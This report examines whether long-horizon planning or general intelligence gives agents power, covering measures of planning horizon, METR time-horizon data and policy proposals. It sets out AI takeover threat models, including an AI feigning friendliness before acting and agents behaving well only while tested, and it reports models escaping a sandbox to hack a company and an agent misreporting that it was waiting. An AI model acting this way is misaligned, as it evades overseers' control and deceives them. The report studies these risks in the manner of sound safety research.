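# Is long-horizon planning the capability that confers power, and how could it be measured?

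## What is meant by planning horizon, intelligence and power

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for the sake of results far in the future. Most skilled work needs little of it. Other engineers can check a bridge design within weeks, but nobody can say with confidence whether a head of state's ten-year reform programme is sound until the country has carried it out. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, applies this distinction to both human occupations and AI systems, separating products that can be judged on their own merits from strategies whose results appear only in the long run.

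Writers on AI risk disagree about how much long-term planning contributes to power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "strategizing", which means making plans to achieve distant goals, among the cognitive superpowers that an AI might develop. Some go further and argue that this ability, more than intelligence in general, would let an agent dominate others. Barak and Edelman grant for the sake of argument that an AI could plan over years, but doubt that it would gain much from doing so. All of them use the words "horizon", "intelligence" and "power", each of which has several meanings, and some of those meanings settle the dispute by definition.

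### Four things called a horizon

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, argues that researchers use "long-horizon" loosely. It distinguishes the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives between sessions. Four other quantities matter more for questions about power: lookahead, patience, task length and persistence. This report uses "planning horizon" to cover all four.

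Lookahead is the number of future steps whose consequences an agent works out before it acts. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* isolates lookahead with a puzzle that people play on their phones. Players trace a path through a grid, collecting every gem without passing through the same point twice. They can solve easy puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem. In harder ones, this leads to a dead end, and players must plan up to eight gems ahead. The experimenters built the puzzles, so they knew how much lookahead each one required, which is rarely known for problems outside a laboratory.

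Patience is the weight an agent gives to later outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, researchers express it as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent values a stream of rewards as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, so each extra step of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental engine, calls this a rule of thumb. The horizon is not a sharp cutoff, since at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its value.

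The effective horizon is counted in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives the examples of an investor who rebalances daily with γ = 0.99, whose effective horizon is 100 trading days, and one who rebalances weekly with γ = 0.95, whose effective horizon is 20 weeks. With five trading days in a week, these horizons are the same length. Agents that act more often need a γ closer to 1 to reach the same length of time. An agent that acts once a minute would need a γ of about 0.999998 to have an effective horizon of one year.

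An observer also cannot infer an agent's patience from a single choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, which an agent with discount factor γ values at 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the other branch gives an immediate reward of 8. Agents with γ below 0.2 take the 8 because they discount the delayed 50 so heavily. Agents with γ above 0.8 also take the 8, because they give nearly full weight to the loss that follows the 50. Only moderately patient agents, with γ between 0.2 and 0.8, choose the first branch.

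Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, and it is used to measure how hard the task is for an AI. The best-known statistic from the evaluation organisation METR, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Persistence, the last of the four, is how long an agent keeps to one purpose through many actions, setbacks and gaps in memory.

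### How the four come apart

Short-sightedness can come from a lack of patience or a lack of lookahead, and *Human irrationality* (2021) models the two separately. It simulates one person with a low γ and another who values everything within h steps fully and ignores everything beyond. It also models a third pattern, common in people, of steep discounting over the near future and shallow discounting over the far future, which no single γ can describe. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) varies only lookahead. Its simulated players play a ten-round trust game between an investor and a trustee, planning 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead, with γ fixed at 1. Players who planned 9 rounds ahead behaved almost exactly like those who planned 7.

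Chess players show that looking far ahead and waiting for a larger reward are only loosely linked in people. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, cite an earlier finding that a grandmaster could look 40 plies ahead, or twenty moves by each side. They offered 25 strong players and 25 psychology students choices such as $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. The players chose the later, larger sum more often than the students (49% of the time against 24%), but still took the earlier money about half the time. The test had only three such questions, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as income.

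An agent can also be patient without looking far ahead, and this kind of patience matters more for AI. The agent can search a few steps ahead and then apply a value function, a learned estimate of all future reward from the position it has reached. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) shows that searching H steps ahead reduces the harm from a faulty value function to at most γ^(H−1) of what it would be for a one-step agent, but adds harm from errors in the agent's model of the world. For γ = 0.9 and five steps, that fraction is about 0.66. In a simulated control task in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), five steps of lookahead did much better than one, and nine ended up no better than five. Such an agent can work toward distant goals without ever forming a long plan, so an evaluator would not find one in its reasoning.

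Task length is the measure that readers most often misinterpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure is not how long an AI can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it. A system can therefore complete work that takes a professional hours without having to work for long itself. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. In a separate note, METR (2026) describes the quantity as the serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

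Some critics object to using task length even as a measure of difficulty. The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's task was three-fifths as hard. This objection is strongest when the tasks come from very different fields, so task length is easier to defend as a measure within software, where most of METR's tasks lie.

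An agent can also persist without foresight. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Long runs like this can be mistaken for ambitious ones. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly notes that fifty actions spent failing at a simple task do not make it a long-horizon one. The number of actions is thus a poor measure of persistence. A better measure would be whether late actions still serve the original purpose and build on earlier ones, a property close to what Chen and colleagues call coherence.

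### General intelligence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions and distills them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), sums the agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. This definition can't help decide whether intelligence leads to power, because an ability to achieve goals almost anywhere is very nearly what power means. Other definitions in the collection include planning in intelligence. A joint statement signed by 52 experts lists it as a component, and the psychologist J. P. Das defined intelligence as "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view", which means that planning and intelligence can't be competing explanations of power.

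Defining general intelligence by test scores avoids both difficulties. Here it means the ability to solve many kinds of problems, as measured by tests that span many domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one such measure, adapted from human psychometrics. It weights ten domains equally, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and vision, and sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Planning accounts for one percentage point, and the sample task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities within a set of constraints. A system that cannot plan could therefore in principle score 99%. That is a weakness in a description of the mind, but it helps in comparing intelligence with planning, because the two scores barely overlap by construction. The overlap with persistence is larger, because storing new long-term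 memories counts for ten points, of which GPT-5 earned none.

### Power and dominance

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether power is the ability to bring things about or control over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes both views. Thomas Hobbes and Hanna Pitkin treat power as a capacity, the means to some future good. For Robert Dahl, A has power over B insofar as A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Some theorists regard power over others as a special case of the capacity, while Pitkin holds that the word has two meanings. Max Weber's definition, the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, falls between these two views. For example, a company that builds a dam despite protests has prevailed against the protesters without making them do anything.

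*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023), a paper on AI risk, distinguishes three notions of power: control over resources that matter to humanity, the robustness of an agent's plans for its own fixed goal, and usefulness for a wide range of possible goals. It illustrates robustness with two travellers taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. On the robustness notion, being more powerful than another agent means having more robust plans. This definition captures something real about money and options, but it builds planning into the meaning of power, which makes the thesis that planners are powerful true by definition.

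For an empirical question, power is better understood as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against opposition. This is close to Levinstein and Rushing's notion of usefulness for many goals, which Alexander Turner and colleagues have developed into a mathematical definition. Including opposition makes a person's power relative to that of rivals, as Hobbes saw. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) quotes a 1640 passage in which Hobbes reduces power to the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal opposing powers cancel out. If he is right, better planning brings no advantage in a conflict when every rival acquires it too.

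Dominance is narrower than power and always describes a relation between individuals. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reports a consensus among researchers who study animals on the biologist Carlos Drews's definition, in which one of two individuals consistently wins their repeated contests and the other yields by default. The dominant individual often gets priority at food, but biologists who used this priority as a stand-in for dominance had difficulty when they found that aggression, mating and access to food often correlate only weakly. *Comparative Investigations of Social Context-Dependent Dominance* treats priority access as an attribute of a dominant position, but notes that a few studies define dominance as priority access.

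Dominance here has the broader sense of lasting priority over others in access to resources or decisions, because a definition based on pecking would exclude companies and AI systems. Findings about animal rank therefore apply only where rank brings such priority. Power and dominance can also occur separately. The top hen in a yard dominates every other hen but can change almost nothing outside it. A laboratory that develops a vaccine changes millions of lives without taking precedence over anyone.

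### Three claims in one

The thesis that long-range planning confers power contains three claims, each of which different evidence could confirm or refute. One is that a long planning horizon is necessary for dominance. This is false as a claim about all agents. Strauss and colleagues note that spotted hyenas and many Old World primates inherit rank from their mothers, and that body size predicts dominance among male elephant seals. The claim remains open for agents that start with no inherited position or physical strength and face opponents able to plan. Many AI systems would fit that description. A clear case of such an agent becoming dominant without planning far ahead would refute this narrower claim.

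Another claim is that a long horizon is sufficient for power, given ordinary means. The condition about means is important. Levinstein and Rushing point out that an AI might begin with internet access but no money or physical presence, and that these starting resources affect which plans are workable at all. A fair test would give competitors the same starting position and vary only how far ahead they plan.

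The last claim is the statistical one that, across many agents, planning horizon predicts dominance better than general intelligence does. It could be true even if the other two are false. Testing it requires measuring both traits separately in the same agents, then checking whether adding the horizon measure improves a forecast that already uses the intelligence score. For all three claims, a researcher also has to specify which kind of horizon they mean, because evidence that deep lookahead wins board games does not show that patience leads to success in markets.

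The answer would change what evaluators of AI systems look for. If dominance comes from planning horizon, a system with vast knowledge and a short horizon could be fairly safe to deploy, while a modest system that began to pursue aims over months would be alarming. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, so limiting horizon might sacrifice little of that usefulness. If dominance comes from general intelligence, such a limit offers weak protection, because a capable enough system may extend its horizon when it needs to. And if dominance depends mainly on position and resources, evaluators would learn more from checking a system's permissions and funds than from testing its planning.

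## The case that long-range planning is what confers power

Writers who link long-range planning to power rarely claim that planning is enough by itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists strategizing as one of six superpowers that would help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization in that area. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists two uses for strategizing, achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.

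In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an early AI improves itself until it has perhaps all six of the superpowers he describes, then draws up a robust long-term plan. It pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and acts openly only later. Strategizing matters most during the covert phase, when the AI must avoid alarming people. But the AI learns to strategize by making itself more intelligent, so the scenario fits the rival view, that general intelligence confers power, about as well.

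In the same chapter, Bostrom also imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is internally coordinated, has no opponents, and is patient and careful about risks to its own existence. He concludes that human-level intelligence would be enough for it to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. If he is right, patience and caution matter more than extra intelligence once an agent passes a fairly modest level of ability. But because the agent has no opponents, the thought experiment can't show that a patient agent would beat impatient rivals.

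### What an AI would need in order to seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes dangerous systems by three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that this model covers what would follow from gaining power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

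Carlsmith's examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans but knows nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner in his sense only if it chose that text to promote an objective of its own. He hypothesizes that suitably intelligent planners with strategic awareness will by default have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He says explicitly that the objectives need not be long-term, so his 2021 account requires planning but sets no minimum horizon.

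In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. Some of these prerequisites concern the AI's abilities. It must be able to search through plans and carry one out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that process. It must then stick to the plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Its search must also include plans for takeover, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how it could take over and what it would gain.

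Other prerequisites concern the AI's goals. The AI must care about bringing about some outcome in the world, and it must have what Carlsmith calls an adequate temporal horizon. This means it must care about consequences far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for it to then use its new power, which is different from being able to plan that far ahead. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

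Even an AI that meets all these conditions might not try to take over. Carlsmith's remaining requirement is that the incentives favour takeover, which depends on how good the best peaceful alternative is, how much the AI values the world it would end up controlling, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

The horizon condition has no fixed length, since an AI that could seize power faster would need less patience. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to require a fair amount of patience, but he calls the classic arguments generally weak on why an AI would have long horizons. The usual reason given is that companies will train AI systems on jobs such as making money over the next year. Such training would be a reason to expect an AI to care about the next year, but it doesn't support the much stronger assumption,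 common in the classic arguments, that an AI would care about the entire future of the universe.

### The proposal to forbid capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed laws to address the worry about long horizons. They focus on long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their central example is an agent that learns by reinforcement to maximize reward over a long period, such as one that earns money on an online retail platform.

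Cohen explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A very capable agent of this kind would notice that it could get the highest reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward. It would then mainly try to prevent interruptions. The probability of an interruption never falls to zero, and using more energy can always reduce it further, so the agent would have a use for every resource it could get. Cohen, Michael Osborne and Marcus Hutter stated the assumptions behind this conclusion in an earlier paper. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gather information when doing so is worthwhile, and be unable to rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would be beneficial. The drawbacks of experimenting with its own inputs must not be too great, and a successful takeover must be possible. The first assumption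 comes close to requiring general intelligence, so the argument concerns planners that are already very intelligent.

Cohen has also designed an agent that shows what the horizon contributes. The agent works in episodes with a human operator inside a sealed room, and pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before any information can leave. It maximizes reward only within the current episode, so it would have no reason to influence the outside world even if it understood perfectly how to. Such an agent can be as intelligent as a long-horizon one and differ only in its horizon, which is close to what a fair test would require. However, the short horizon removes the agent's motive for seeking power, and might not reduce its ability to gain power if something else gave it a motive.

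Cohen and his co-authors see the greatest difficulty in testing. If a developer tests whether an agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity, the agent might take it. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognizes the test, and understands that people will deploy it only if it passes, has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen adds that researchers could spend years showing that fake opportunities work on the most advanced agents of the day, and the results would provide no evidence about the first agent able to see through them.

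Studies of existing systems can't settle this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They judged that the evidence weighed slightly against these models having situational awareness, which covers an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. But the models are now more than a year old, and Cohen's argument predicts a negative result for weaker models.

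The article's main recommendation is that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley institute where Cohen worked. The article also calls for mandatory reporting and controls on production. In the interview, Cohen suggested defining "sufficiently capable" by listing dangerous capabilities, as Toby Shevlane and colleagues had done in 2023, and estimating the resources and training needed to produce an agent that has them. The rules would exempt systems trained with less computing power than some threshold and systems that only imitate people. Internationally, he proposed treaties with verification, or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. He accepted that the rules would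 catch some harmless systems, and wanted governments to relax them once researchers could show which planners were safe.

The ban thus applies only to systems that meet both its definition, which is based on planning horizon, and its threshold, which is based on general capability, with computing power as a rough proxy. It would still allow long-horizon agents with little ability and highly capable systems with no long-term objective. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which is closer to what they do in practice. Such a rule would have to distinguish sustained plans from long runs of failed attempts.

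*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, objects that Cohen and his co-authors misunderstand reinforcement. In psychology, a reward only has to make the response that led to it more likely next time, and the animal or machine doesn't have to want rewards. The post adds that a system built to want them would do its task no better, and perhaps worse. This is a good reason not to assume that every system trained with rewards will plan to obtain more of them. The objection is weaker against the article's definition, which covers only systems designed to choose plans by their expected long-term results. It is unclear how many future systems will fit that definition. Cohen himself described the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text.

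### From a distant goal to power

Together these writers describe a causal chain with four links, and planning ability accounts for only part of it. The chain starts with a distant goal, which makes general-purpose resources worth having. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts survival, information and improved thinking as forms of power along with resources, because each helps an agent pursue whatever goals it has. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad criticizes this link, on which the leading arguments for AI power-seeking depend. Patience is what matters here, because many resources take a long time to become worth the effort of getting them. But near goals can also make power useful when an agent can get it quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes AI models that left their sandbox and hacked into the company Hugging Face for the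 sake of a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to escape, and their goal extended only to the end of the test.

The agent then has to plan a route from its current position to those resources. Lookahead helps because some routes make sense only several moves in. General intelligence probably helps more, because an agent can't search for routes that its model of the world leaves out. AlphaGo looked many moves ahead but had no route to anything outside Go. Carlsmith likewise expects an AI to start considering takeover plans when it becomes smart enough to understand them, and he doesn't suggest that it would first need to search more deeply.

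The most promising routes often require a sacrifice at the start, and accepting it takes patience. Suppose an agent can give up one unit of reward today for a larger reward in a year. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, it will refuse unless the later reward is at least 39 times as large. With a factor of 0.999, about 1.4 times is enough. Two agents with the same knowledge and the same lookahead could make opposite choices about the same investment. Extra intelligence wouldn't change the impatient agent's choice unless it helped the agent find a faster route.

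Finally, the agent needs persistence to carry the plan through setbacks, which is where Carlsmith's condition about sticking to a plan applies. A patient agent can still fail if, months later, it has lost track of its purpose or begun pursuing an incompatible goal. When a setback makes the old plan useless, the agent also needs intelligence to find a new one.

### Whether planning is necessary or only helps

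Carlsmith's prerequisites apply to agents that *seek* to take over, so they don't prove that power in general requires long-range planning. He counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover, which makes planning necessary by definition. An agent could also gain power without aiming at dominance. Carlsmith notes that takeover scenarios may begin with AI systems that aim only for somewhat more freedom or somewhat better odds of survival, though he expects such systems to aim at takeover directly at some point. Each early gain might need only a short plan.

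The horizon condition also makes intelligence and patience partly interchangeable. An AI that could take over within a day would need to care about little more than the following week, and its success would be explained by its capability rather than its long horizon. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on takeover being this easy. When takeover is slow and uncertain, a longer horizon matters more, but so do the risks. An AI that wants a single paperclip has little reason to try to conquer the world to secure it if the attempt carries a 1% chance of losing it. The case for planning is therefore strongest in intermediate cases, where an agent could gain dominance but only over months or years.

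Comparing humans with other animals doesn't settle the question either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against Bostrom that a large increase in brain size before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. Carlsmith makes a similar point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Both examples count against a simple link from intelligence to power. The missing ingredient could be planning, but it could equally be language or accumulated culture.

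None of these works compares agents of equal intelligence and different horizons to see which gain more power, so they don't test the statistical claim that horizon predicts dominance better than intelligence. Uuk and colleagues assess eight properties relevant to loss of control, including agency, persuasion and self-preservation, but don't list planning horizon separately. Bengio and Cohen, two of the ban's proposers, don't single it out either in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with colleagues. That paper lists long-term planning beside deception and persuasion among the key capabilities that the most advanced AI systems are rapidly developing.

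Some people who doubt that AI will take over still support a weaker claim. Barak and Edelman accept that only systems with long-term goals could be rivals to people, though they expect long plans to give such systems little advantage. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* grants that AI systems may have goals, act as agents and surpass people in intelligence, but expects them to prefer trade to conquest, because war is wasteful and the losers risk being shut down. Such an AI might sell its services and build up wealth lawfully. Patience would still help, since an AI that saved and invested its earnings would end up with more influence than one that spent them at once.

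## The case that general intelligence confers power and a longer horizon follows from it

General intelligence may be what confers power, and long-range planning may be only one of its products. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky begins his essay *The Power of Intelligence* by noting that early humans had no claws, armour or venom, yet their descendants built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon. He answers the objection that success also takes charisma, money or guns by saying that charisma comes from the brain and that people had to invent money and guns. He credits a single ability, finding paths through "the great web of causality", with taming fire, building aeroplanes and curing smallpox.

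### Planning as one product of a general ability

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares humans with animal specialists. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but people in machines have flown faster and gone deeper. Evolution selected humans for neither feat, so Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the advantage to learning. They illustrate it with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route from her house to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can plan a way to anywhere and avoid rush-hour traffic.

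Beth plans well because she has a good model of the town. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, applies the same idea to evolution. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that he had moved a digger wasp's cricket while she was inspecting her burrow. He did this forty times in a row, and each time she dragged the cricket back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp from another colony stopped inspecting after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably go further and picture what more twigs would do to a leaking dam. On this account, animals gained foresight gradually as their brains became better at modelling the world, and each small gain was useful long before any animal could make a long plan.

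Several older definitions of intelligence include planning, and so does the one in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which treats it as part of steering events toward some outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good prediction itself takes planning, for example to design experiments, so prediction and planning depend on each other. They also concede that they have no formal measure of generality, and without one nobody can check whether generality predicts power better than planning does. Their main example compares whole species, so it can't show that the more intelligent of two people, or of two AI systems, will end up with more power.

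MIRI's *The Problem* lists two requirements for completing complex tasks in a world full of surprises: general skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles, and a disposition to keep going without losing focus. The second requirement isn't purely a matter of intelligence, and a test of knowledge or reasoning wouldn't measure it. In an earlier post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argued that AI systems' weakness at long tasks and their lack of anything like desire are "more-or-less the same fact". If he is right, companies that train AI to finish long projects will also make it more tenacious, and the longer horizon will come partly from that training.

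### Long tasks as many short steps

A more technical version of the view treats a long task as a series of short ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. To find how many steps the agent can complete with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln p = ln s, and therefore

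n = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, a step reliability of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. The longer horizon comes from making fewer errors and requires no extra lookahead or patience. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slow, because a gain of less than one percentage point on single steps can make the longest feasible task ten times longer.

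They also ran an experiment that removed the need to plan. Each language model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add that to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary the knowledge, so the models could fail only in execution. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no more knowledge at the end than at the beginning. If size is a fair proxy for general capability, this supports the view that a longer horizon follows from it.

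However, the models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the formula doesn't account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were just as vulnerable. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

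Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason afresh before answering in each turn didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers didn't fully solve it, though deleting the earlier turns helped. A change in training method therefore removed a weakness that a large increase in size had not. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, but the result counts against the idea that a longer horizon comes automatically with a generally better model.

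### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

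Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322), however good the agent is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, within the margin of error. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes 80% horizons as roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which is further from the prediction.

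A constant failure rate fits the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

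Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, κ, sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. He estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. Hamilton also found that more powerful models failed less often overall, but κ had no clear relation to model size. General progress had lengthened AI's horizons without giving it the human pattern of rarely failing late in a task.

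Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish that much, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that fit the one-hour result would predict 22% for the two-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate appears to fall with time even though it is constant within each task.

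Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model from another developer showed a larger drop in a similar test. A model's reliability on a given step can therefore vary with the length of the task, so multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can overstate how well it will do on long ones.

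These uncertainties matter most for plans that an agent can attempt only once. A 50% success rate may be enough for writing software, where a user can discard a failed attempt and try again, but a covert bid for power might need a rate closer to 99%. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's usual curve does, and the two curves fit the existing data about equally well.

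### When an agent can repair its mistakes

The compounding formula treats every error as fatal. If the agent instead repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At a step reliability of 99%, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten has a 50% horizon of 693 steps instead of 69, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors. Early repair is worth even more if errors make further errors more likely, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

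An agent can't always repair its errors. Checking takes extra steps, which can introduce new errors, and some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The agent also has to know what a correct result looks like. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on short tasks. An agent working alone would have to obtain that verified value itself.

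Noticing errors probably draws on general intelligence, since an agent that understands a task can tell when a result looks wrong. METR's researchers attribute the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better use of tools, and "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". That fits the view that a longer horizon follows from broader abilities, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

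### Carrying out a plan and choosing one

Defenders of planning can fairly reply to the step-by-step account that executing a given plan reliably is different from choosing a good one. A company can keep flawless accounts while spending all its money on a product nobody wants. Sinha and colleagues separate execution from planning, which they define as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and they supplied the plan themselves. They describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

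Suppose a project involves 1,000 routine steps, each with a 99.99% chance of success, and ten strategic decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right. If any error makes the project fail, it has a 32% chance of success. Making the routine steps perfect would raise this only to 35%, but raising the decisions to 95% would bring it to 54%. Strategic errors are also harder to repair because feedback is delayed. An agent can recheck a sum immediately, but it may not learn that it entered the wrong market until it has spent the money.

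Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that choosing a plan is also problem-solving, and that Beth chooses good routes because she understands the town. This is plausible, but they would have to give up the claim that a longer horizon is *only* higher step reliability. Their explanation would then depend on good judgement about distant consequences, and they would still need to show that this judgement improves at the same rate as scores on ordinary tests.

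### Whether AI abilities rise together

If a longer horizon follows from general intelligence, an AI system's scores on other tests should predict how well it does on long tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity and that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. A system could then be excellent at mathematics and poor at long projects, or the reverse.

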